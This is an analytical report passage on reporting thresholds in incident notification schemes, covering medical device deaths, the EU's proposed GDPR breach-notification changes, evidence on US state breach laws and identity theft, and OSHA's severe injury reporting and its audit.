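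Reporters often put deaths in the wrong category. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an analysis that found nearly a quarter of the database's device-related deaths filed under "injury", "malfunction" or "other". If so, the full number of death reports is about a third higher than a search by category suggests. The database received some 83,000 death reports between 2008 and 2017, so the corrected number would be close to 110,000.

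Mistakes happen in the other direction too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found only two reports labelled "death" among the AI devices it studied. Both concerned users of the same blood glucose monitor, and both described the death as unrelated to the device.

A label can also hide how severe an event was, even when the reporter has followed the rules. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* reviewed 6,930 reports on a type of catheter that treats irregular heartbeats with electrical pulses. It classed 600 of them as strokes or closely related events, of which 559 were labelled "injury", 23 "malfunction" and 18 "death". Reporters had marked 101 of the 600 as life-threatening. The review sorted reports by keyword, so some of the 23 "malfunction" reports may mention a stroke without describing one. The 559 "injury" reports are a bigger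 problem for tracking safety. That label covers both a stroke that leaves a patient disabled and damage that a surgeon repaired, so the number of "injuries" could stay level while the injuries became more severe.

### Who decides whether an event counts

How much a definition distorts the record depends on who applies it. Some thresholds are clear-cut, such as a death or an amputation. Others require judgement, such as whether a data breach is likely to harm people, or set a quantity, such as days off work or the cost of damage.

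| Threshold | Who decides | How to game it | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line: death, amputation, hospital admission | Often an outsider, such as a doctor | Keep the event just outside the definition | Match reports against hospital or death records |
| Judgement: a breach "likely" to harm people, a device that "may have" caused a death | The organisation that would have to report | Settle every doubt in favour of silence | Reassess the organisation's file on events it did not report |
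| Quantity: more than seven days off, damage above a set sum | Whoever counts the days or estimates the cost | Bring the worker back a day early, or estimate low | Ask the worker, check invoices, look for a cluster just under the limit |

Clear-cut definitions of a reportable event are the easiest to audit, as matching Michigan's hospital records with employers' reports showed. But they can still treat similar injuries differently. OSHA exempts hospital stays for observation, so an employer may have to report only one of two similar injuries, and has little say over which in an emergency. The bigger drawback is that definitions based on harm leave out near misses, such as a machine missing a worker's hand by an inch.

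Even a numerical threshold depends on how its unit is defined. The British rule counts consecutive days, including weekends and rest days but not the day of the accident, as the safety magazine SHP explained when the rule changed. A worker hurt on a Monday who returns on the Tuesday of the following week has missed seven days, and the employer need not report the injury. If the worker returns on the Wednesday, the employer must report it. This gives managers a reason to press for an early return, although the rule limits that incentive by also counting days when the worker is back but unable to do normal duties.

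The UK government also argued that a seven-day threshold would match the "fit note" system, which requires a medical assessment for workers who are off for longer. This makes the threshold easier to audit, because nearly every reportable absence should have an outside document. Employers must still record injuries that keep a worker off for more than three days, so an inspector could also check whether more absences end on exactly the seventh day than before 2012.

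For an HSE study, researchers contacted a sample of workers whose injuries employers had reported in the first half of 2012, and compared the workers' accounts with the employers' reports, including the number of days off. This method can detect reports with the wrong details or category, but not injuries that employers left out, because the sample came from the reports.

A threshold set in money also covers less serious accidents as prices rise. Suppose a scheme covers accidents that cause more than $10,000 of damage. If repair prices rise by 3% a year, damage that costs $5,600 to repair today will exceed the threshold in twenty years. Reports will increase even if accidents do not, unless regulators raise the threshold.

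Judgements are the hardest to check, because the organisation with the most to lose decides whether it has anything to report. Germany's device regulator recorded 184 deaths linked to devices from 2005 to 2015, about 17 a year, while the American database received more than 8,000 a year. The American population is about four times as large, so the American rate per person is over a hundred times the German one. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* attributes the low German figure to underreporting, unclear definitions and lenient rules, but how much each contributed is unknown. In either country, a report may be missing because the manufacturer sincerely doubted its device was involved or because it preferred not to know, and the record can look the same in both cases.

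### Europe's 72-hour rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising a judgement threshold of this kind in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation that discovers a breach of personal data currently has to notify its regulator, within 72 hours where possible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is likely to be high. The proposal would apply the high-risk test to both duties and extend the 72-hour limit to 96 hours. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how organisations would file through a single EU reporting point that also served cybersecurity rules.

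The proposed wording would reverse the default for doubtful cases, as LexBlog (2025) points out. At present, an organisation must report an incident unless a risk is unlikely, so doubtful cases go to the regulator. Under the proposal, it would report only if a high risk is likely, so doubtful cases would stay in its own files.

Suppose organisations discover 1,000 breaches in a year and judge 600 to be harmless, 300 to carry some risk and 100 to carry a high risk. The regulator should receive 400 reports under the current rules but would receive 100 under the proposal, a fall of 75% with no change in security. If organisations are wrong about one in ten of the middle group, 30 of those 300 breaches are high-risk. The regulator would then not learn of 30 of the 130 high-risk breaches, or 23%, and neither would the people affected. Today a regulator that disagrees with an organisation's assessment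 can order it to tell those people, but only if the regulator knows about the breach.

The data protection authorities, which receive the reports, nevertheless support the change. In February 2026 their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the higher threshold would greatly reduce organisations' paperwork without weakening the protection of personal data. The regulators' support carries some weight, since they would lose information they have received for years and presumably know how much of it they use. But they are not neutral, because the change would also spare them a lot of work.

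National governments added some safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, keeps the duty to document every breach, whether or not the organisation reports it. The EDPB would also publish a common list of circumstances in which a high risk is likely, and review it at least every three years. The list would replace part of the judgement with a fixed rule, which is easier to apply and audit. Organisations would still have to assess each breach themselves, so they could not treat the list as complete.

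The governments also disagreed about the deadline. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, earlier drafts had kept 72 hours because several governments wanted quick notice when highly sensitive data leaked. That was a sound reason, since each day of delay does more harm if only the worst breaches reach the regulator. The government chairing the talks then moved to 96 hours because others wanted a more ambitious simplification. The note also records complaints that the package had come without an impact assessment.

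A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make almost no difference to most companies, because a first report will be sketchy anyway and the details follow later. If so, the higher threshold is the important part of the reform.

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position. It includes the 96-hour deadline and revises which breaches organisations must report (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). It also replaces the proposed single EU reporting point with one in each member state (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position. In June a draft from its civil liberties committee proposed deleting several of the GDPR changes (Tar, *Stronger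 privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). By October members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to a count by the privacy campaign group noyb (*Ranking*). In early November 2026 the 72-hour rule and the lower threshold were still the law.

### How much should a scheme ask for?

One argument for a broad definition is that it gives early warning. RIDDOR covers injuries and certain "dangerous occurrences", which APSE's *Changes to RIDDOR reporting* (2012), a briefing for local authorities, describes as near misses. Kevin Bridges of the law firm Pinsent Masons defended collecting data on both injuries and significant near misses because the statistics give a benchmark for measuring trends. Changes to the definition make that benchmark less reliable, however, and Britain changed its definition twice in eighteen months.

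But a broader definition also means more work for those who report and more unimportant reports for those who read them. The British government promised that the 2012 change, along with other measures, would save companies thousands of hours a year. Even 10,000 hours, spread over 30,000 reports, would be twenty minutes per report. Brightmine's *RIDDOR reporting under review* predicted that the savings would be small and that few employers would notice them. Breach reports probably cost more, since they can involve lawyers and technical investigators.

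Noise matters most when the regulator has too few staff to study every report. In the earlier example, the broad rule yields 400 reports, 130 of them about serious breaches, and the narrow rule yields 100 reports, all serious. If staff can study only 200 reports and pick them at random, they find 65 serious breaches on average under the broad rule and 100 under the narrow rule. The broad rule finds more only if they can study more than about 308 of its 400 reports.

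The result changes if the regulator sorts the reports first. It could read the 100 that organisations rated as high-risk, then use the remaining time on 100 of the other 300. It would find about 10 more serious breaches, or 110 in all. The broad rule is then better for the regulator, but organisations would have to file 300 more reports to expose at most 30 misjudged breaches. That is at least ten reports for each one, which seems reasonable if the breach involves medical records but excessive if it involves an old mailing list.

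A narrower duty might also make organisations careless about the events it no longer covers. For HSE's *Research to explore the effect of post 'Common Sense, Common Safety' amendment*, researchers interviewed 40 British employers by telephone about the 2012 change. A few worried that firms would stop acting on injuries that kept a worker off work for four to seven days, but most were not concerned. Employers described RIDDOR as a minor influence on how they managed safety, behind their duty of care, pressure from customers and the cost of injury claims. Some liked having fifteen days instead of ten to report, because they had longer to investigate.

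The forty employers were describing their own conduct to researchers working for the regulator, so they were likely to present themselves as conscientious. Their answers fit the steady number of major-injury reports after April 2012, but the definition of a major injury changed again eighteen months later, which left little time for any decline in safety to show in those reports. If the employers were right, narrowing the rule did little harm because the old rule had done little to improve safety.

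Britain and the EU's May draft both adopt a compromise in which organisations record a wide range of incidents but report only a narrow subset. This reduces paperwork, leaves records for inspectors, and lets careful firms learn from their own minor incidents, but it makes patterns across firms harder for regulators to see. OSHA's Atlanta office could spot the run of food-slicer injuries only because it received reports from many shops. A regulator could recover some of that view by regularly collecting a sample of the unreported records, which would also show whether organisations were deciding honestly what to report.

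## Do breach notification laws improve data security?

Researchers have tested breach notification laws more than most other notification schemes, partly because American states adopted them one at a time. Most studies measure whether identity theft fell afterwards. Others count breaches or track changes in firms' security spending, software and savings. Estimates of the effect on identity theft range from no reduction to a reduction of about a tenth, and the findings on firms also conflict.

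### How no effect became 6%

The earliest nationwide test, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008), compared identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in states with and without a law. It found no statistically significant effect in complaints from 2002 to 2006. A banking trade paper reported that the laws don't reduce identity theft, but *Please read more carefully* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called this claim simply wrong. Suppose, for example, that the best estimate is a 2% fall, with a margin of error of five percentage points either way. The result is not significant because that range includes zero, but it also includes a 6% fall.

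The estimate grew as the researchers added years of data. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported an average reduction of 2% in data up to 2007. With data up to 2009, the reduction was about 6%, the figure in the journal version, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). In *Recommended*, the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2010) quoted Romanosky's explanation that the extra years provided more observations and gave firms and consumers time to respond. The adoption dates support this, since 19 of the 28 states with a law at the end of 2006 had adopted it that year. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one.

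In a later manuscript, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used the staggered adoption of these laws to compare 50 states over 16 half-years. They adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws that give people free credit reports or let them freeze their credit, which makes it hard for thieves to open accounts in their names. After these adjustments, identity-theft complaints fell by 5.7% on average (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). The researchers found no sign that states with the most identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison.

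The result is less robust than that interval suggests. When the researchers measured complaints per 100,000 residents instead of in percentage terms, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than lax ones. When they split the effect by time since adoption, they found a clear fall of around 3% at about one year, but no reliable effect at six months or after eighteen months.

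Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found a significant fall in identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change from 2005 to 2019. The benefit may have faded as people grew used to breach letters. Or it may have spread across state borders, since the laws generally apply based on where the customer lives rather than where the firm is. Many firms in states that passed laws late would therefore already have been complying with other states' laws.

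The method may also hide an effect. Both studies used a regression that compares each adopting state with all the others, including those that already have a law. Suppose a law cuts identity theft by 2% in its first year, 4% by its second and 6% by its third. If a state adopts two years after its neighbour, its identity theft falls by 2% in the first year, but the neighbour's falls by another two points in the same year, so comparing them would show no effect. The problem grows as fewer states remain without a law, and by 2014 only Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota had none.

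### Telling a regulator and telling customers

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024), the study of consumer complaints that Wei and Heim cite, avoids this problem and examines the laws' provisions separately. It uses FTC complaints from 2000 to 2020 to compare each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states that had not adopted it.

Suppose a state had 90 complaints per 100,000 residents before its law, and two states without the law had 100 and 80, an average of 90. If that average later rises to 110 while the adopting state rises to 100, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 10. The method works only if the average tracked the adopting state closely for years before the law, and Kesari measured how far apart they were.

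| Provision | Change in complaints per 100,000 residents | Change in % | Average mismatch before adoption (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −4.50 | −5.55 | 0.113 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58 | 0.073 |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.71 | 0.021 |
| Fixed time limit for telling consumers | −7.88 | −9.32 | 0.459 |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.66 | −3.40 | 0.026 |
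| Notice required for encrypted data if thieves also took the key | −15.65 | −11.46 | 0.030 |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +5.15 | +4.91 | 0.011 |

Kesari concludes that the basic duty to notify consumers has little effect and that a federal law copying it would achieve nothing new. But Kesari's estimate of that effect, 5.55%, is almost identical to the 5.7% that Romanosky and colleagues presented as evidence that the laws work. Kesari's conclusion about a federal law holds whether or not the basic duty works, because every state already has it.

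Notice to a regulator looks more useful. A state attorney general who learns of a breach can investigate, seek a court order, make the firm compensate customers or impose a fine. In 2018 state attorneys general jointly won $148 million from Uber over a breach. A study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, used a different method with data up to 2015 and also found less identity theft where firms had to tell regulators and credit agencies. This agreement matters because the two studies reached opposite conclusions about encryption rules, time limits and exemptions for low-risk breaches.

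It is unclear how requiring firms to notify regulators would reduce identity theft. Kesari classes the requirement as one that helps consumers protect themselves, because an attorney general may be better than a firm at reaching them. But firms may also improve their security because they fear an investigation, and the complaint figures cannot separate the two explanations. Regulators' budgets limit both effects. Kesari cites figures showing that California's attorney general had $5 million and 23 lawyers for all consumer protection work. State attorneys general mostly pursued the largest breaches, so better-funded offices might achieve more.

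The rise in complaints where firms must report even low-risk breaches is harder to explain. Kesari's working paper put the rise at 4% (its abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*), and the published estimate is 4.91%. More notification letters may lead more people to notice fraud and complain, although Kesari found little evidence for this. Another possibility is that exempting low-risk breaches makes firms investigate. To use the exemption, a firm usually has to establish that harm is unlikely, and New Jersey requires it to keep a written record of that finding for five years. A firm that must always notify has less reason to find out how bad the breach was. If this explanation is right, the compromise in which firms record many incidents but report few may improve security as well as reduce paperwork.

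The encryption result fits the idea that firms respond to a specific incentive. Most states excuse firms from notifying customers when thieves take only encrypted data, because thieves can't read it without the key. Many of these laws did not say whether firms must notify customers if thieves also take the key. Closing that gap brought the largest fall in the table. California's legislators wanted the change to encourage firms to encrypt their data, rather than to produce more notification letters. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose breach laws exempted encrypted records (discussed in Murciano-Goroff, 2019, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*).

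These results are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Kesari's summary table gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell from it whether the smaller effects differ reliably from zero. The match between adopting states and their mixtures is by far the worst for time limits. The model's listed controls, such as age, education and internet access, do not include a state's other breach provisions. If a legislature adds regulator notice, a time limit and an encryption clause in a single bill, the analysis may attribute the same fall to each of them. The percentages therefore can't be added together.

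One of the published dollar figures is also wrong. Kesari values each identity theft at $6,900, which is $1,300 in losses plus 200 hours of the victim's time at the average wage. By this method, regulator notice saves $243 million a year nationwide. The table lists the cost of having no low-risk exemption as $345 million, but the same method gives about $117 million for 5.15 extra complaints per 100,000 residents.

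### Why identity theft is a weak measure of security

Identity theft is the outcome most of these laws mention, and the FTC has counted it in every state for years, but it is only loosely linked to any firm's security. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* puts the chance that a breach victim later suffers identity theft at around 2%. Thieves also get people's details from stolen wallets, household rubbish and fake emails. Victims may not discover the crime for months or years, and many never complain to anyone.

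Nobody knows what share of identity theft comes from breaches. In an FTC telephone survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% of victims did not know the cause and 12% traced the theft to their dealings with a firm, or 27% of those who knew the cause. In a study of US Secret Service cases, a firm was the source in 26.5% of the cases where the source was clear. In another survey, the share was 35%.

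The manuscript's abstract describes the 5.7% as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the researchers measured complaints about all identity theft. If breaches cause 27% of the total and the laws reduce only that part, a 5.7% fall in the total means a fall of roughly 21% in identity theft caused by breaches.

*fall in breach-related identity theft = fall in all identity theft ÷ share caused by breaches*

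The same calculation for Kesari's estimates gives 35% for regulator notice and 42% for the encryption clause. It seems unlikely that a clarification about stolen keys prevented two-fifths of all breach-related identity theft. If most victims who did not know the cause had suffered a breach, the share due to breaches could be as high as 68%, and the three effects would fall to 8%, 14% and 17%. Still, the larger estimates probably also reflect other factors, such as other measures the same states took against fraud.

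Breach letters may also prompt complaints that victims would not otherwise have made. Romanosky and colleagues allowed for this by counting mentions of identity theft in two newspapers from each state, and their result held. The newspaper counts are a sensible check on general awareness, but they do not measure whether receiving a letter makes a person more likely to complain.

A narrower outcome would be more closely linked to breaches. Kesari's 2022 study used complaints about medical identity theft, in which someone uses another person's identity to make false health insurance claims (abstract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *ID Theft*, 2022). It tested a 2016 change in California that required breach letters to explain what had happened, how, and what to do about it under standard headings. Hospitals and insurers hold most medical records, so these complaints should point towards organisations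 more often than complaints about credit cards do. But they are much rarer, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

Even a perfect count of identity theft would be an incomplete measure of data security. A hospital may leak patients' diagnoses without anyone losing money, and a thief may steal a company's designs without touching personal data. Identity theft can also fall because banks block suspicious transactions, even if the firms that lost the data change nothing.

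### Did firms have fewer breaches or better security?

Vaaler and Greenwood compared states before and after they adopted a notification law, using breaches listed by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse from 2005 to 2019. They found no significant fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. This held across types of firm, breach and law, including laws that let residents sue. They describe these as precise estimates of no effect, rather than results too noisy to interpret.

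Even a precise estimate of the effect on breach counts can miss an improvement in security, because a law that makes more breaches public can leave the count unchanged even if firms suffer fewer of them. Romanosky and colleagues declined to use breach counts for this reason. Vaaler and Greenwood's result makes a large improvement less likely, since the rise in publicity would have had to offset it almost exactly, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

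Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found the opposite. They also compared early and late adopters, but followed individual firms instead of state totals, and found that firms suffered significantly fewer breaches under the laws. A fall in breaches is more striking than a fall in identity theft, because a disclosure law should increase the number of known breaches. But a firm that hid its breaches, or stopped looking for them, would also seem to have improved. Because two careful studies conflict, the number of breaches is not good evidence for or against the laws.

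The steps firms take to protect their computers are easier to interpret. Murciano-Goroff examined the web servers of 213,810 American companies. Web servers often reveal which version of their software they run, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, had saved this information along with the pages. Old versions contain known weaknesses, and Murciano-Goroff confirmed that firms running them were more likely to be hacked. Updating costs money because a firm may have to take its website offline or rewrite parts of it.

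The study focused on California's 2002 law, since no other state had one until 2005. It compared companies based in California with companies based elsewhere. Banks and other financial firms served as a check, because a federal law already required them to disclose breaches, so California's law should not have affected them. After the law, Californian firms ran server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. For the average firm, whose software was roughly a year and a half old, this meant about ten days. Among the thousand most popular websites, the gain was about a month.

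This is some of the clearest evidence that a breach law changed firms' conduct, and the change was small. The estimate is probably too low, because an Oregon retailer with Californian customers also had to obey the law and may have updated its servers too. But even an effect three times as large would have made the average firm's software only a month newer. Server updates are also only one part of security, and they don't show whether a company encrypted its records or trained its staff to recognise fake emails.

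*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that listed firms were more likely to increase investment in cybersecurity after their state passed a breach notification law. Investors also demanded a lower return for holding these firms' shares, a sign that they saw less risk. This drop in required return was smaller for firms that had already dealt with their cyber risks, as one would expect if better security caused it. Law professor David Thaw, in *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, calls breach laws a major driver of data protection in American organisations. His view fits the spending results better than the server results, although higher spending does not always improve security much.

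### Do customers punish a breached firm?

Lawmakers hoped the fear of losing customers would make firms improve their security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers do leave. Telang also co-wrote the study that produced the 6% estimate.

In September 2014 the home improvement chain Home Depot admitted that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers through its tills. The researchers obtained a large bank's records of the debit card purchases it had processed at 302 of the chain's stores over the twenty weeks around the announcement. The breach had affected every store, so they had no unaffected group and instead compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. Angry customers of the first group could easily shop elsewhere, so those stores should have lost more sales.

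The estimated effect on sales was zero, and it stayed close to zero for distances from one to six miles. The margin of error was about 18% either way, so a 10% drop in sales could have gone undetected. The estimate for store visits was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally, such as customers putting off a new kitchen.

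The study is too narrow to support the researchers' suggestion that breach disclosure laws may be ineffective. They tested one kind of punishment at one retailer, and Home Depot's customers had little reason to switch if their banks refunded the fraud. A journalist, rather than the company, broke the news, so the case is also a better test of publicity than of the legal duty to notify. Other studies suggest that losses are modest and short-lived. One that the researchers cite found that customers of a retailer with several sales channels spent less through the breached one, but the effect wore off and some customers moved to the retailer's other channels. Another, cited by Kesari, found that after a local breach people switched from cards to cash for a while and put off some purchases.

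Investors also forgive breaches quickly. One study that Romanosky and colleagues review found that share prices fell 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. The data broker ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees after its breach but was still valuable enough for a larger company to buy it. The retailer TJ Maxx put the cost of a breach of more than 47 million customer records at $178 million, but a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

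Firms face other costs from exposure besides lost customers. Home Depot's warning to investors listed lawsuits, liabilities and repair costs, but not lost sales. If firms fear the costs it listed most, a breach law will work better when an official who can impose them receives the notice. Kesari's results for regulator notice and the right to sue both fit this. The right to sue had a much smaller effect, perhaps because American courts often dismiss claims from customers who cannot show a financial loss.

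### Insider selling, hoarded cash and the four-day rule

Disclosure duties can also affect insider trading and security investment. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that insiders made larger profits from selling shares after their states began to require disclosure. Insiders who knew of a breach could no longer hope it would stay secret, but they could sell before the news came out. Firms in states with stricter laws, and those with a higher risk of a breach, invested more in security. The extra profits were concentrated in the high-risk firms that did not.

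*Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that firms also held more cash after their states passed a notification law, and that firms that suffered a breach went on to hold more cash and invest less. This suggests that managers took the cost of disclosure seriously. But the extra cash helps pay for lawyers and notification letters after a breach and does not prevent one.

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a federal rule aimed at investors. Listed companies must disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning important to investors, rather than within four business days of discovering the intrusion. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay, but they still have some control over the date. A short deadline gives insiders less time to sell on private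 knowledge, provided that the company does not put off the decision.

The effect of the SEC rule on security is hard to estimate. Most listed companies had to comply from December 2023 and smaller ones from June 2024, so researchers can compare the two groups for only about six months. That may be long enough to detect a change in share trading, but not in the number of breaches, since firms need years to replace old systems. Smaller companies could also prepare before their deadline.

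The GDPR raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because its notification duties took effect throughout the EU on one day in May 2018. Among the parts of the American state laws, notice to a regulator has the most consistent evidence behind it, which counts against the proposal to raise the EU's threshold for such notice. Kesari's finding on low-risk breaches suggests that a higher threshold for telling consumers may do no harm, but the GDPR already has one.

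### Do the laws help victims even if firms do not change?

Of the four routes from a report to safer conduct, the regulator's use of reports has the best support, although the only evidence for it is an apparent effect on identity theft. Exposure has a small effect on server software and probably a larger one on spending, but the fear of losing customers seems to explain little of it. The evidence that firms learn from their own breaches is indirect because it depends on one explanation of the low-risk exemption. None of these studies tests whether firms learn from each other's notices.

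Supporters of the laws can reply that this misses half of their purpose, which is to help people protect themselves. A woman who learns that a clinic has lost her social security number can freeze her credit right away, whether or not the clinic improves its security. Some results fit this account. The fall that Romanosky and colleagues found was clearest about a year after adoption and then faded. They suggest that consumers may have taken precautions while the letters were new and later stopped paying attention. Kesari's large estimate for time limits would also make sense if early warnings let people act sooner, though that estimate is the least reliable in the table.

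But most people do little with a warning. In a survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach letters. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people whom ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, and Kesari puts take-up of such offers at 9% to 30%. Few letters in an early study told people which of their data had been stolen, and Massachusetts forbids firms to say how the breach happened or how many people it affected.

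By the earlier calculation, if breaches cause 27% of identity theft, the laws must have prevented 21% of breach-related cases to reduce the total by 5.7%. If 10% of recipients acted on their letters, they could prevent at most 10% of those cases, even if their precautions never failed. If 30% acted, their precautions would have to work 70% of the time, but precautions often can't prevent the theft. A credit freeze blocks new accounts but not the misuse of an existing one, and monitoring detects fraud only after it has begun. Some people who turn down monitoring change their passwords or cancel a card, so the letters probably prevent some thefts, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 5.7% reduction.

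Notification laws may also help victims limit their losses. The abstract of the 2008 paper suggested that the laws might reduce victims' average losses even if they didn't reduce the number of thefts. A survey firm that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that losses were 21% lower when people detected the fraud within a week. A victim who catches a thief after one purchase instead of twenty still counts as one complaint, so a law could save people a great deal of money without changing the complaint counts that researchers have used to judge it.

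The reply therefore partly justifies the letters, but it isn't evidence that they make data safer. It also suggests a better design. Kesari proposes automatically enrolling everyone affected by a breach in identity protection and letting them opt out. The firm would then pay to protect everyone affected, rather than the one in ten who respond to a letter, and the higher cost would give it more reason to prevent another breach.

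## Do injury reporting rules make workplaces safer?

Under OSHA's severe injury rule, the agency usually asks an employer that reports an injury to work out what went wrong and fix it, whereas a data breach notice often leads only to a letter to customers. The rule is therefore a good place to look for evidence that organisations learn from their own incidents, but no published study appears to show whether it has reduced injuries. The strongest evidence on workplace safety concerns the publicity that follows when inspectors catch a firm breaking the rules.

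### What happens after an employer reports

After an employer reports a death within the required 8 hours or a severe injury within 24, the local OSHA office either inspects the workplace or leaves the employer to investigate. Galassi (2016), in *Revised Interim Enforcement Procedures for Reporting Requirements under 29 C.F.R. 1904.39*, told the agency's regional offices how to choose between the two.

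Inspectors must visit after any death, any incident that puts two or more workers in hospital and any injury to a worker under 18. They must also visit if the employer had a similar incident in the past 12 months, has a record of grave violations, or reports a hazard that OSHA has made an enforcement priority, such as machinery that causes amputations. For other reports, the office's director weighs 13 questions, including whether the employer has already removed the hazard and how many workers are still exposed to it. If the director decides a visit isn't justified, the employer investigates the incident.

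OSHA starts an employer inquiry by telephoning the employer within a day. Within five working days, the employer should explain in writing what caused the injury and what it has done about it, and attach evidence such as photographs, new procedures or training records. It should also post OSHA's letter where workers can see it. If the reply is late or inadequate, the director may send an inspector. OSHA may also visit workplaces from a random sample of closed cases to check the employers' answers.

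Employers might hesitate to write down their own failings for an agency that can fine them. Galassi therefore promised that OSHA would not use an employer's inquiry to cite it for hazards it had found, as long as the employer was working hard to correct them and workers were not exposed to a serious hazard. The last condition weakens the promise, because an employer that honestly investigates an amputation will often find a serious hazard.

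Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, including 7,636 hospital stays and 2,644 amputations. Manufacturers reported 57% of the amputations but only 26% of the hospital stays. Michaels was confident that the response to these reports had removed the potential for "many more thousands of injuries", but gave individual cases as evidence rather than figures on later injuries.

Some employers made impressive changes after serious injuries. At a meat plant in Missouri, a blender started up while a man was cleaning it and cut off both his lower arms, which surgeons reattached. The employer redesigned the machine's computer controls and changed its safety interlocks. After a chipper operator lost an arm at an Idaho sawmill, the owner closed the mill for a week and put electrical shut-offs within reach of every worker, which was more than OSHA required. Some employers stopped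 giving prizes for not reporting injuries and began rewarding staff who removed hazards.

Changes like these probably prevent injuries at the workplaces that make them. Whether the programme prevented thousands of injuries depends on how many other employers made similar changes, which OSHA rarely checked.

### What the auditors found

The Department of Labor's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reviewed the programme's first two years in *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018). It found that employers reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries between January 2015 and April 2017. In response, OSHA carried out 10,475 inspections and employers carried out 14,834 inquiries.

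The auditors randomly sampled 50 deaths and 100 severe injuries from the reports up to September 2016 in three of OSHA's ten regions. OSHA had inspected after 37 of the 100 injuries and left the other 63 to employers.

| What the auditors looked for in the 63 employer inquiries | Cases |
|---|---|
| A detailed description of the fix the employer planned | 63 |
| A recorded reason for letting the employer investigate | 13 |
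| Evidence that the employer had corrected the hazard | 26 |

OSHA had not made a single follow-up visit to check an employer inquiry, in the sample or anywhere else.

The auditors estimated that 87% of all employer inquiries lacked a recorded reason, sufficient evidence of a fix, or both. A missing reason is a gap in OSHA's paperwork, but only missing evidence bears directly on safety, because it leaves OSHA unsure whether the hazard remains. Evidence of a fix was missing in 37 of the 63 sampled cases (59%), and with so small a sample the true share could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower.

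In one of these cases, a heavy scale slid off a platform as a worker was hoisting it with a crane, and broke both his ankles. The employer promised to add supports to the cart and train its painters by a certain date. OSHA closed the case a day after receiving the plan. In another, a worker at an oilfield services company lost a finger, and OSHA closed the case on the day the plan arrived. OSHA had no way of knowing whether either employer kept its promises.

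OSHA also let employers investigate some cases that its own rules required it to inspect. The auditors found 906 such cases among the 12,364 employer investigations up to September 2016, and 858 of them fell under the enforcement priority on amputations. They blamed OSHA for not stressing the requirement. Inspectors may also have been unable to keep up with the roughly seven amputations that employers reported each day.

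Employers who reported late were often not fined. In the sample, 21 reports arrived between 2 and 47 days after the incident, and the auditors judged that OSHA should have fined the employer in 17 of those cases but did not. Across the whole programme, OSHA issued 1,865 citations for late reporting, with initial penalties totalling about $5.2 million, or roughly $2,800 each. The standard penalty had been $5,000 since March 2016.

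The audit is often cited for its estimate that employers fail to report half or more of severe injuries. The auditors did not count these injuries themselves but relied on Michaels's estimate and on a Massachusetts study, which found that employers had reported only 38 of the 120 most serious amputations in workers' compensation records. They also surveyed the 26 states that run their own safety programmes. Nine replied, and only two gave an estimate based on compensation data. One put the unreported share below 25% and the other at about 50%. The later Michigan study suggests that the audit's estimate is about right.

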